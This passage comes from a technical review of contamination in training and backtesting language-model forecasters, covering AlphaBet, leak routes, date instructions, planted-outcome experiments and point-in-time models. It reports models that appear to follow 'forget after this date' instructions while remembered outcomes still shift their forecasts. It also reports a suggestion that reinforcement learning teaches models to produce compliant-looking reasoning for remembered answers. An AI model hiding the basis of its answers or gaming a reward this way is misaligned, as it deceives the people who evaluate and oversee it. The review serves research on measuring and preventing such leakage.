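| Release of the weights | April 2025 | July 28, 2025 |
| Training events | January 2024 to April 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 |
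| Main test events | May to August 2025 | March to May 2026 |
| Training questions or events | 52,183 | 1,028 |

The events come from Forecast-Dojo, which combines Polymarket questions with an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. The policy forecasts each event at several dates over its course, usually three or four, and can search only articles from up to that date. Each time, it searches, reads, can also run calculations, and assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The reward is the negative Brier score, minus penalties for bad formatting, and GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same question and date.

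The table gives results for the 230 test events. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Most probable outcome correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForesight's method | 42.8% | 0.765 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
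| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained | 50.0% | 0.624 |
| Polymarket prices | 64.5% | 0.498 |

AlphaBet also improved from 51.3% to 57.9% on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions. Evidently, a policy can learn to forecast from about a thousand events whose outcomes could not have been in its earlier training data.

For the comparison with OpenForesight's method, Ye, Zhang and colleagues generated 52,183 new questions from articles published between August 2025 and February 2026, so the two training sets are equally clean. OpenForesight's method trains a policy to give one answer from fixed excerpts, while the test rewards searching and giving a probability for every option. This mismatch may explain the method's poor result, so the comparison doesn't show that a thousand good events are better than 52,000 generated questions.

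To find out what AlphaBet had learned, Ye, Zhang and colleagues gave it and the untrained model the same articles. AlphaBet's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When they kept the forecasting model the same and replaced the untrained model's choice of articles with AlphaBet's, the score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, AlphaBet scored 0.765, barely better than the 0.771 from giving every option the same probability. The test without articles works as a closed-book probe, and its result is what one would expect from a model that doesn't know the outcomes.

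### What the proof assumes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove that their reward encourages the policy both to find good evidence and to report honest probabilities. The proof requires that nothing reveals the outcome except news from up to the forecast date. They state this as two equations, where "notes" means anything the policy wrote down at an earlier date:

P(outcome | question, date, all news so far, evidence found, notes) = P(outcome | question, date, all news so far)

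P(outcome | question, date, evidence found, notes, forecast) = P(outcome | question, date, evidence found, notes)

The first equation means that the articles the policy found contain no information about the outcome beyond what the dated archive as a whole supports, which can fail if an article has a false date. The second means that the forecast contains no information about the outcome beyond the evidence and notes it is based on, which fails if the policy remembers the outcome.

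If both equations hold, the policy's average shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the evidence the policy found supports a 60% chance of an event, while all the available news would support 70% in half of these cases and 50% in the other half. With the Brier score, the information gap is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the policy reports 90% instead of 60%, the reporting gap is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, for a total shortfall of 0.20. The policy can reduce this shortfall by searching better or by reporting the probability its evidence supports.

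This argument fails if the policy remembers the outcome, because it then doesn't need evidence. The release date rules out outcomes remembered from pretraining, but the policy can still learn outcomes during training, when it sees each event at several dates. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use any memory of how the event turned out, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

### Overconfidence without memory

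Remembered outcomes could teach a policy to make extreme forecasts, but clean outcomes can have the same effect if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues show that, in large groups, this division pushes the reported probabilities toward

q̃(k) = [q(k) / σ(k)] / Σ [q(j) / σ(j)]

where q(k) is the probability of outcome k that the evidence supports, σ(k) is how much the scores vary within a group when k happens, and the sum runs over all outcomes. (A small constant added to each σ is left out here.)

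If an event has an 80% chance and the forecasts in a group are all close to 80%, small differences between them change the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this imbalance, so the rarer cases where the event doesn't happen lose most of their influence. The formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%, and training pushes the policy toward that instead of 80%.

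Both AlphaBet and Turtel and colleagues' experiments support this. In AlphaBet, Ye, Zhang and colleagues used a logarithmic reward and got a Brier score of 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, while accuracy hardly differed. In Turtel and colleagues' runs, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Because the division can make a forecaster overconfident, overconfidence is not good evidence that the training data were contaminated.

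### Leaks that a date does not stop

A newspaper article may cover an event late or mention an old one in passing, so a question based on that article will seem newer than its answer. Chandak and colleagues have the question writer propose a resolution date, and use the article's publication date if that is earlier. For the test questions, they also had another model search the web for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and they report keeping 64% of the questions at this step. They skipped this search for the training questions because of the cost. Even a training set made entirely from articles published after a model's release could therefore contain outcomes from before the release.

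The news that the policy reads can also reveal the outcome, because websites update articles without changing the publication date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024 that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. This makes live search engines especially risky, and both OpenForesight and Forecast-Dojo use stored copies of articles instead.

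A stored copy can still have the wrong date if the publisher edited the page before the archive copied it but left the old date in place. Ye, Wang and colleagues used the publication date for 58.6% of articles, the modification date for 28.3% and the date of the copy for the rest. As an extra check, Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 most relevant articles for each event and flagged any that revealed the outcome. This should catch the most obvious leaks, but the policy writes its own searches and may find articles outside those 15.

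The order of search results can leak information even when every article has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search system built later can have learned which old stories turned out to matter. OpenForesight and AlphaBet both rank articles with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which came out in June 2025. This model could have learned about OpenForesight's training events, but not AlphaBet's, which all happened after its release. A builder can prevent this leak by using a ranking model from before the events, or a method that only counts matching words, though the search results may be worse.

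### Questions chosen with hindsight

A question's presence in a dataset can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a set of resolved questions in 2025, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that similarly followed from the collection date. Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by that date.

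Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without any news, and it answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The model predates the events, so it must have learned clues in the wording. A policy can learn the same clues during training and earn rewards without remembering or forecasting the events.

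OpenForesight's open-ended questions avoid the bias toward yes, but their wording can still reveal part of what happened. For example, the question about Ukraine's prime minister implies that parliament will confirm someone by July 17.

Forecast-Dojo's filters also depend on how events turned out. To ensure that market prices were meaningful, Ye, Wang and colleagues kept an event only if people had traded the winning option on most days. An election won by an obscure candidate would tend to drop out, so a policy could learn to overestimate heavily traded options. Another filter removes events in which market prices made the actual outcome nearly certain but keeps those in which they made a wrong outcome nearly certain, which would teach the policy to underestimate favourites. The test events went through the same filters, so the main test would not reveal either bias. AlphaBet's gain on FutureX,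 which does not use these filters, suggests that the biases do not account for most of what it learned.

### What a date split costs

Lee and colleagues are concerned that a date split leaves too little training data, but this is a bigger problem for some kinds of document than for others. Forecast-Dojo began with 13,671 Polymarket events from June 2025 to February 2026. Filters for length, trading, uncertainty and news coverage removed about 90% of them, leaving 1,338. A cutoff at the release date of GLM-4.5-Air then removed fewer than a quarter of those, leaving 1,028. News is also plentiful enough that Ye, Zhang and colleagues could generate 52,183 questions from seven months of it. Novels and research papers accumulate more slowly, and someone building a dataset cannot generate more of them on demand.

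Any such collection loses value as newer base models appear, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge for fixed sets of forecasting questions. All of OpenForesight's training questions were too old for GLM-4.5-Air, which came out three months after the last of them resolved. AlphaBet's training events are too old for any model released after February 2026. The method for making questions can be reused, but someone has to wait for new events and pay for new questions. OpenForesight's training set cost about $2,200 to generate, so the wait is probably the bigger obstacle.

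A short training period also limits what a policy can learn. An event has to begin and end within the period, which rules out questions about the distant future. Half of AlphaBet's training forecasts had a horizon of eight days or less. Major events in the period, such as a change of government, also affect many questions at once, so a thousand questions may provide much less information than a thousand independent ones would.

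Paleka and colleagues give an example about forecasting contests that also shows the problem for training. A hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a period has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of happening. Before the toss, the right forecast for each event is 1/2. A policy trained in a period when the chance is 2/3 will learn to forecast 2/3. Its average logarithmic score, where higher is better, is −0.64 per question if the next period is the same and −0.87 if it is the opposite. If the two are equally likely, its expected score is about −0.75, which is worse than the −0.69 from always forecasting 1/2. AlphaBet's test period begins the day after its training period ends, when many of the same circumstances probably still held, so a test in a later year would be a better check.

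The policy ages while a builder waits for events, so a date split encourages builders to train older models. GLM-4.5-Air was seven months old when AlphaBet's training period ended. In Ye, Wang and colleagues' tests on the same 230 events, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar research tools and no special training in forecasting, had a Brier score of 0.554, compared with AlphaBet's 0.626. To train a newer policy, a builder has to wait for enough events to happen after its release, or use earlier events and accept that the policy may remember some of the outcomes.

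## Measuring how much remembered outcomes raise forecasting scores

In a backtest, a forecasting model predicts events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. If the events fall before the model's knowledge cutoff, some of its score may come from memory. A task builder who can't wait for new events needs to know how much. Nearly all the evidence is about test scores, and most conclusions about training rewards are inferred from it.

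### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when all the questions were still open. If the instruction worked, they argue, the models should do equally well on both groups.

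Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

Asking the models to reason before answering made little further difference. An automated audit found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning, and human checkers agreed with the audit on 94% of a sample of 36. But the absence of such references doesn't rule out memory. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model reasoned from past wars that the chance was around 10–20%, then forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A forecaster could have good reasons to go below a starting estimate, so readers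 can't tell whether memory lowered the number. This is a problem for projects such as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which scans reasoning for leaked outcomes, although it also uses only models whose stated cutoffs precede the questions.

The three models trained with reinforcement learning to reason had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064, and 0.097 against 0.067 when all the models reasoned first). Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that such training rewards both correct answers and compliant reasoning, so a model that remembers an outcome learns to make an acceptable argument for it. That is plausible, but the models in the two groups also differ in size and developer, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after this training.

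Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found a similar gap between models' claims of knowledge and their accuracy. They asked about 2,226 dated economic facts, such as US inflation in June 2023. Each question offered several values, and each value appeared in two options, one claiming to know the outcome already and one claiming to predict it. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of the previous month cut its claims of knowing from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy. Even without a date instruction, when GPT-5 denied knowing a fact, it still picked the right value 75% of the time for facts within its knowledge window, compared with 33% for later ones. A builder who screens questions by asking the policy whether it remembers the outcome would therefore keep many whose outcomes it does remember.

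*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results. Telling the model an earlier date changed its answer about 82.5% of the time on questions that asked directly for a fact that had changed, such as who is president. It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but one that draws on its knowledge of the pandemic will say 2021. On these indirect questions, two reasoning models succeeded 48% to 72% of the time, and two ordinary models 13% to 20%.

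Li, Wang and colleagues used a different test, which may be why their result for reasoning models looks like the opposite of this one. A model can pass their Olympics question by working out what people expected in 2018. Most forecasting questions have no single expected answer, and a memory can move a probability by a few points without changing anything else in the response. Reasoning may therefore help a model answer as if it were an earlier date without removing the memory's influence on its forecasts.

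### Recent knowledge can look like memory

Li, Wang and colleagues' main result compares questions from before and after the models' cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this kind of comparison can make a clean model look contaminated. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and compared each forecast's Brier score with a human crowd's. They then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, even though they couldn't have seen any of the outcomes.

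Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model knows more about the background to an event one month after its cutoff than to an event a year after it, and this knowledge is legitimate. When they limited all five models to the same few months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The margins of error were around 0.04 to 0.05, so some of the original gaps could remain undetected, but the result fits their explanation.

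These false alarms are nearly as large as the 0.07 that remained after the instruction in Li, Wang and colleagues' study. That study also used a fixed date, so a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. We should expect it to do better on the earlier ones anyway.

Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder for people. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, using predictions from each question's first two weeks. This makes a large difference in general difficulty unlikely. But the forecasters had current news for both sets of questions, so the check doesn't address recency or the fixed date.

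Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge. Let g be the number of days from the model's cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Leaving out differences in difficulty between questions, the model's average error is

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

where m₀ is the error it would make with legitimate knowledge only, and L is the reduction due to leaked outcomes. After the cutoff, L is zero. Before it, L can be zero or positive, and the backtest reveals only the difference between m₀ and L. The quantity of interest is the inflation B, the average of L over questions from before the cutoff.

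Suppose the average error on those questions is 0.15. The error without remembered outcomes could also be 0.15, which would make the inflation, B, zero, or it could be 0.25, which would make B 0.10. Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, B could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions makes the 0.15 more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

The upper end is unrealistic, because a model would reach it only if its forecasts were always certain and always wrong when it didn't remember the outcome. If those forecasts do at least as well as answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, B is at most 0.10. Even so, the score could come from a skilled model that remembers no outcomes or an unskilled one that remembers some. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't settle which it is either, since the earlier questions might be harder and memory might be making up the difference.

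### A jump at the cutoff or a clean control

Separating the two takes outside information, and Zhang and Stadie propose two sources. One is the cutoff date itself. Background knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, while memory of outcomes should stop there. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff therefore measures memory:

J = m(just after the cutoff) − m(just before the cutoff) = L(just before the cutoff)

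Testing for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff reveals little about memory of older events. It may understate memory even near the cutoff, because the latest outcomes have had little time to appear on the web. The test also requires the right cutoff date. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on their economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023, so a test at the stated date would miss the drop.

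The other source is a control model that can't have seen the outcomes but benefits from recent knowledge as much as the tested model does. Subtracting the control's change in error removes the effect of recency:

B = (error after − error before, tested model) − (error after − error before, control)

Li, Wang and colleagues ran a cross-model check that fits this formula. They compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On later questions, after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. The estimate is (0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204), or about 0.09.

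Both models answered the same questions, so neither difficulty nor the distance from January 2023 is likely to explain the result. This makes the result better evidence of leakage than the 52% figure. Still, the comparison covers only one pair of models in one quarter and has no margin of error. DeepSeek's training data also included about three more months of news, so some of its advantage may come from coverage of the run-up to events rather than of their outcomes.

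The estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. A weak model gains little from recent knowledge, so subtracting its change leaves the estimate too high. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a Qwen3.5 model, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significantly above zero.

In forecasting tests of current models, the clearest sign of memory was a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's score at its December 2025 cutoff, measured against forecasts that earlier GPT models had submitted before the outcomes were known. With other developers' models as controls, the jump was 0.034 and not significant, possibly because those models had learned some of the same outcomes.

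Five other models had better scores on older questions but showed no significant leakage after the adjustment. They may still have some leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. The jump method did detect well-documented contamination on LiveCodeBench's dated programming problems, where it found excess drops of 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff.

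### Half a memory earns three quarters of the gain

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P(honest) + w × Y

Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w, from 0 to 1, is how strongly memory pulls the forecast toward Y. The pull multiplies the honest forecast's distance from Y by 1 − w, so it multiplies its Brier score by (1 − w)². Memory therefore removes a share of the honest Brier score equal to 1 − (1 − w)², or w(2 − w).

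The table shows this for an event that happened and that the model would honestly have given a 30% chance.

| Strength of the pull, w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Memory also improves a score most when the outcome is surprising. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, its Brier score would be 0.01, and a half-strength memory would lower it by only 0.0075. In the table, a half-strength memory lowers the score by 0.3675, 49 times as much. A few surprising outcomes can therefore account for most of the inflation in a model's score, and an average contamination rate won't show this.

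The formula assumes that memory always moves forecasts toward the truth. To test this, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same general text, adding invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The articles stated the outcomes for one model and omitted them for the other. With one article per question, the model given the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better than the other model's. With 64 copies of each article, the difference was 0.063. There was no effect on questions without planted articles.

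At 64 copies, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups the researchers checked. It predicted too large a gain for the hardest questions, where the pull was only about 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier questions. The model therefore used its memory less on the questions where memory could have raised its score most.

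The experiment also shows that a jump can overstate how much remembered outcomes improve scores. The informed copy had a jump of 0.052, but the planted outcomes had improved its scores by only 0.024 per question. Part of the difference arose because planting the outcomes also worsened the model's scores after the artificial cutoff. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model began to lean toward "no" on everything. This did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but it did more afterward, where more than a third were "yes".

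### What a model without the memory scores

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) show in *Reading or Remembering?* that chance can be the wrong baseline for a closed-book probe. They gave models only a date and asked whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above or below 2%. They used AUC to measure how well the answers separated the two kinds of quarter, where guessing scores 0.5.

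For comparison, the researchers used small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. One whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64. That text could have included 47 of the 100 outcomes, but the model still scored 0.59 on the other 53. A model can score this well without memory of the outcomes if it associates certain periods or calendar words with strong growth and the association happens to hold. The score was only 0.48 when the researchers used a different model for each date, always one trained on text from before the outcome.

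Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six were clearly better than the 0.48 baseline after correction for multiple comparisons, which is good evidence that they remember something about past growth. The lowest score, 0.66, would suggest contamination if compared with 0.5, but it is barely above the 2011 model's score. The probe also couldn't show whether models remember individual quarters or only which years were good.

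Arunkumar and colleagues also checked Min-K%, the membership test based on a text's least probable tokens, by searching OLMo-2's pretraining data for exact passages from statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Across all the documents, Min-K% separated those found in the data from the rest with an AUC of 0.77. Among documents of the same type and year, the AUC was 0.54, which is not significantly better than guessing. The test had mostly been distinguishing documents by their era and by whether they were statements or minutes. Duan and colleagues found the same weakness when they matched Wikipedia articles by date.

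The researchers then tested whether memory improved forecasts of economic growth. Each model read the committee's documents and rated them on five scales, and a statistical model combined the ratings with economic data. Using ratings from models that could have memorized the outcomes, instead of ratings from memory-free models, changed the forecast error by anywhere from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% reduction. With 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more. A memory of growth could affect the forecast only through the five ratings, so a model asked for the growth rate directly might benefit much more.

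### From scores to rewards

The partial-memory formula applies directly to a training reward based on the Brier score, such as AlphaBet's. Suppose a policy makes eight forecasts of an event that happened. Seven are honest forecasts of 0.3, each with a reward of −0.49. In the eighth, a half-strength memory raises the forecast to 0.65, for a reward of −0.1225. If GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the eighth forecast gets an advantage of +0.32 and the others −0.05. With a perfect memory, the eighth forecast would get +0.43, so the half-strength memory again gives 75% of the full benefit. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the eighth forecast gets +2.65 with either memory. In practice the honest forecasts would differ, which would partly hide the effect of a weak memory.

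With a right/wrong reward, the gain from memory is proportional to how often the policy recalls the answer, so partial memory gets no such bonus. If the policy recalls the answer in a share w of its attempts and otherwise succeeds with probability p₀, memory raises the success rate by w(1 − p₀). Recalling the answer half the time therefore gives half the gain of recalling it every time.

How much memory inflates a score is a poor measure of how much it harms training. Perfect recall in every attempt inflates a score the most, but GRPO reinforces recall only when it varies within a group of attempts at the same question. A builder therefore needs to know how much it varies, which none of these estimators measures.

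The date instruction may become even less useful in training. If forecasts closer to the remembered outcome receive a higher reward, training reinforces disobeying the instruction. A builder could also reward the model for following it. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning designed to make models respect a date reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But the leaks it describes include citing closing prices from after the date, and Li, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can stop mentioning such facts while they still influence its forecasts.

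A more direct test would measure the jump at the policy's cutoff before and after training, using held-out questions from both sides of that date. Training shouldn't give the policy new background knowledge that stops abruptly at the cutoff, so a larger jump afterward would suggest that the reward had strengthened recall. The questions must be held out because training on earlier events could teach their outcomes and create a jump by itself. Judging by Zhang and Stadie's tests, though, even several hundred questions might not reveal a change smaller than about 0.05.

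## Keeping documents and models apart by design

A task builder doesn't have to measure what the policy has memorized, or filter out memorized documents, if the policy never had a chance to learn the hidden content. Recent documents meet this condition, but they are scarce and don't stay recent for long. Builders can also use unpublished documents, train a policy whose pretraining text stops at an early date, change the content of old documents, or ask about public facts that models remember poorly.

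### Documents that were never public

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) started with 35 research ideas that had never appeared on the internet. In an earlier study, expert researchers had carried out each idea, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the method it was supposed to beat, dropped the ties, and asked their trained system to pick the better method in the remaining 33 pairs. It was right 21 times (63.6%). Memory cannot explain this result, but luck might, because random picks would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

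This was a test, but a training set of 1,000 such tasks would take about 100,000 hours of research. A builder would more likely license existing documents, such as a company's internal reports or private code.

A private document protects the reward only if the information in it is private too. A policy may never have seen the headlines from Dow Jones Newswires, a subscription service that researchers use to study stock returns, but it could easily have learned from free websites that a company went bankrupt. An internal report on a failed experiment is safer, unless the company later published the result.

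Private documents can also lose their protection once a builder uses them. If the builder sends them to another company's model to write the tasks or grade the answers, that company has a copy. Training on the tasks can teach the policy what the documents contain, so the builder needs to reserve some documents for testing.

### Removing a document and everything written about it

A developer can instead choose public documents, delete them from the pretraining data, and use them for tasks later. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did something similar in their memorization experiments, where they randomly selected which texts to exclude from training. The documents left in the data can then serve as a control.

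Removing a document from the training data is easier than removing everything written about it. If a developer deletes every copy of a novel, the data may still contain reviews that give away the ending, study guides that summarize each chapter, and essays that quote the important conversations. A chapter plan requires only the gist, which all of these supply. Wei, Godbole and colleagues' results with rewritten biographies suggest that these texts may even teach the gist better than the novel does.

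Spiesberger and colleagues found that ordinary filters miss most reworded text, so the developer also has to search for the document's title, author and characters' names, and have a model judge whether each text it finds reveals the hidden part. Testing the pretrained model with closed-book questions can show whether anything important got through.

Withholding a famous novel from a model would mean deleting a large amount of criticism and ordinary conversation about it, and some of this text would still remain in the training data. An obscure paper with few citations is a much better candidate. Someone has to choose the documents before pretraining begins, so a builder who starts from another developer's model can't use this method.

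### What a marker string can do

Some publishers add a marker string, a long random code, to their files with a request to keep them out of training data. A developer who wants to comply can find and delete every marked file with a simple search.

The marker does nothing if a developer ignores it, and it protects only the text it is attached to. Someone who pastes a problem into a forum will probably leave out the marker, and a reviewer who summarizes a paper has no reason to include it. Adding a marker to an old document also does not affect the unmarked copies already on the web.

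A marker can also reveal whether a model has trained on a file. A code of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on it. If the builder has access to token probabilities, comparing the real code with 999 unpublished random codes is a more sensitive test. A model that has never trained on the real code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability. The age and style of the text, which distort the results of tests such as Min-K%, don't affect this one because all the codes are random strings in the same format.

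A positive result shows only that the model was trained on text containing the code, which may also appear in other files or in discussions of the marker. Giving each document its own code reduces this problem. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a model may not memorize a code that appeared once in its training data, and it may have learned the document's content from an unmarked copy.

### Models whose training text stops early

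If a model is trained only on text from before a book was written, nobody has to search the training data for reviews and summaries of the book, because that text can't contain any. Economists have built several families of these point-in-time models to test forecasting methods on past data.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) first trains on text published before 2000, then continues training year by year, saving a model after each year's text. The two resulting series are ChronoGPT, which generates text, and ChronoBERT, which is better suited to classifying it. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) returns to continued training, with a larger model and much more text.

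| | ChronoGPT | DatedGPT | PIT-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million, later about 1.5 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Annual cutoffs | 1999 to 2024 | 2013 to 2024 | 2013 to 2024 |
| Training text | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, plus 65 billion from later years | About 100 billion tokens per model | 1 trillion tokens by the last model |

The cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. Yan, Tang and colleagues date each page by when a crawler, a program that collects web pages, copied it. A page copied in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, but it cannot describe anything that happened in 2016. Publication dates are less reliable. The follow-up paper *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that scanned print documents can carry the wrong date.

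Teaching a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, because modern people or models write most of the example answers. He et al. had GPT-4.1 examine each example and kept only those it rated as certain to contain nothing from after 1999. Yan, Tang et al. had a modern model write new questions and answers from each year's web pages, using only words from the source page and a fixed list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This should keep out later facts, although the modern model could still favour topics that later became important.

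### Testing the boundary

To look for leaks, He and colleagues asked each of their yearly models to name the winners of six presidential elections and complete sentences about six major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event fell within their training period, and none of 76 when it came later. They also did not name any future president correctly.

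The test would catch a large leak, but it covers only twelve famous facts and could easily miss a small one. Because the models are so limited, a wrong answer is also weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data. Every version from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 presidential election, although all of their training data included Barack Obama's presidency.

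Yan, Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on company news headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This test covers far more material than the test about presidents, but a few misdated pages would hardly affect an average over thousands of headlines. The crawl dates are probably better evidence of a clean cutoff than either test.

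### How much later text helps

Economists want to know whether models trained on later text predict past stock returns better. They usually measure this with the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return divided by its volatility. In the table, each dated model scored news from the years after its cutoff, and the model beside it had trained on text from most or all of those years.

| Study | Sharpe ratio, dated models | Sharpe ratio, model with later text |
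|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, ChronoBERT | 4.80 | 4.90 (Llama 3.1) |
| He and colleagues, tuned ChronoGPT | 0.95 | 1.76 (Llama 3.2) |
| Yan, Tang and colleagues, tuned DatedGPT | 3.20 | 3.65 (DatedGPT, 2024 cutoff) |
| Yan, Tang and colleagues, PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 (PIT-4B, 2024 cutoff) |

He and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that the advantage of later text is modest. The second comparison shows a large gap, but Llama 3.2 is also bigger and was trained on much more data. They therefore say only that at least 54% of the apparent predictability (0.95/1.76) remains without leakage.

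Comparing models from the same family is fairer. Yan, Tang and colleagues had each model label headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's stock, then estimated

next-day return = β₁ × (dated label) + β₂ × (later label − dated label) + other terms

If β₂ is positive, the later model tends to be right when the two disagree. For the tuned DatedGPT, a typical difference between the labels was associated with an extra return of 0.264 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance. For PIT-4B, the extra return was 0.401 percentage points.

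Some of the 0.264 points may come from better reading of the headlines. DatedGPT's average score on language tests rises from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model, even though both were trained on the same amount of text. The 0.264 points therefore probably overstate what memory contributed.

Kelly and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their own PIT-4B models. The dated versions did about as well as the final version, and the tuned dated version's portfolio earned over 11% a year that the final versions' portfolios could not account for. The results may differ because the groups used the models differently. Yan, Tang and colleagues asked directly for a label, which a memory of the stock's later price could change. Kelly and colleagues turned each article into an embedding and used earlier months to fit a statistical method for using the embeddings. A memory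 could then help only if it affected the embeddings consistently from month to month. The studies also covered different years, and one predicted daily returns while the other predicted monthly returns.

Memory may also hurt a model's results in a new period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports that in the second of its two market periods, larger standard models did worse than smaller ones, while larger point-in-time models did better.

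Withheld-document tasks are closer to the direct question than to the embeddings, because the policy has to produce the hidden content. But few people write about a headline's effect on a stock, so none of these figures indicates how well a model would remember a novel or an election.

### What a dated model can and cannot do

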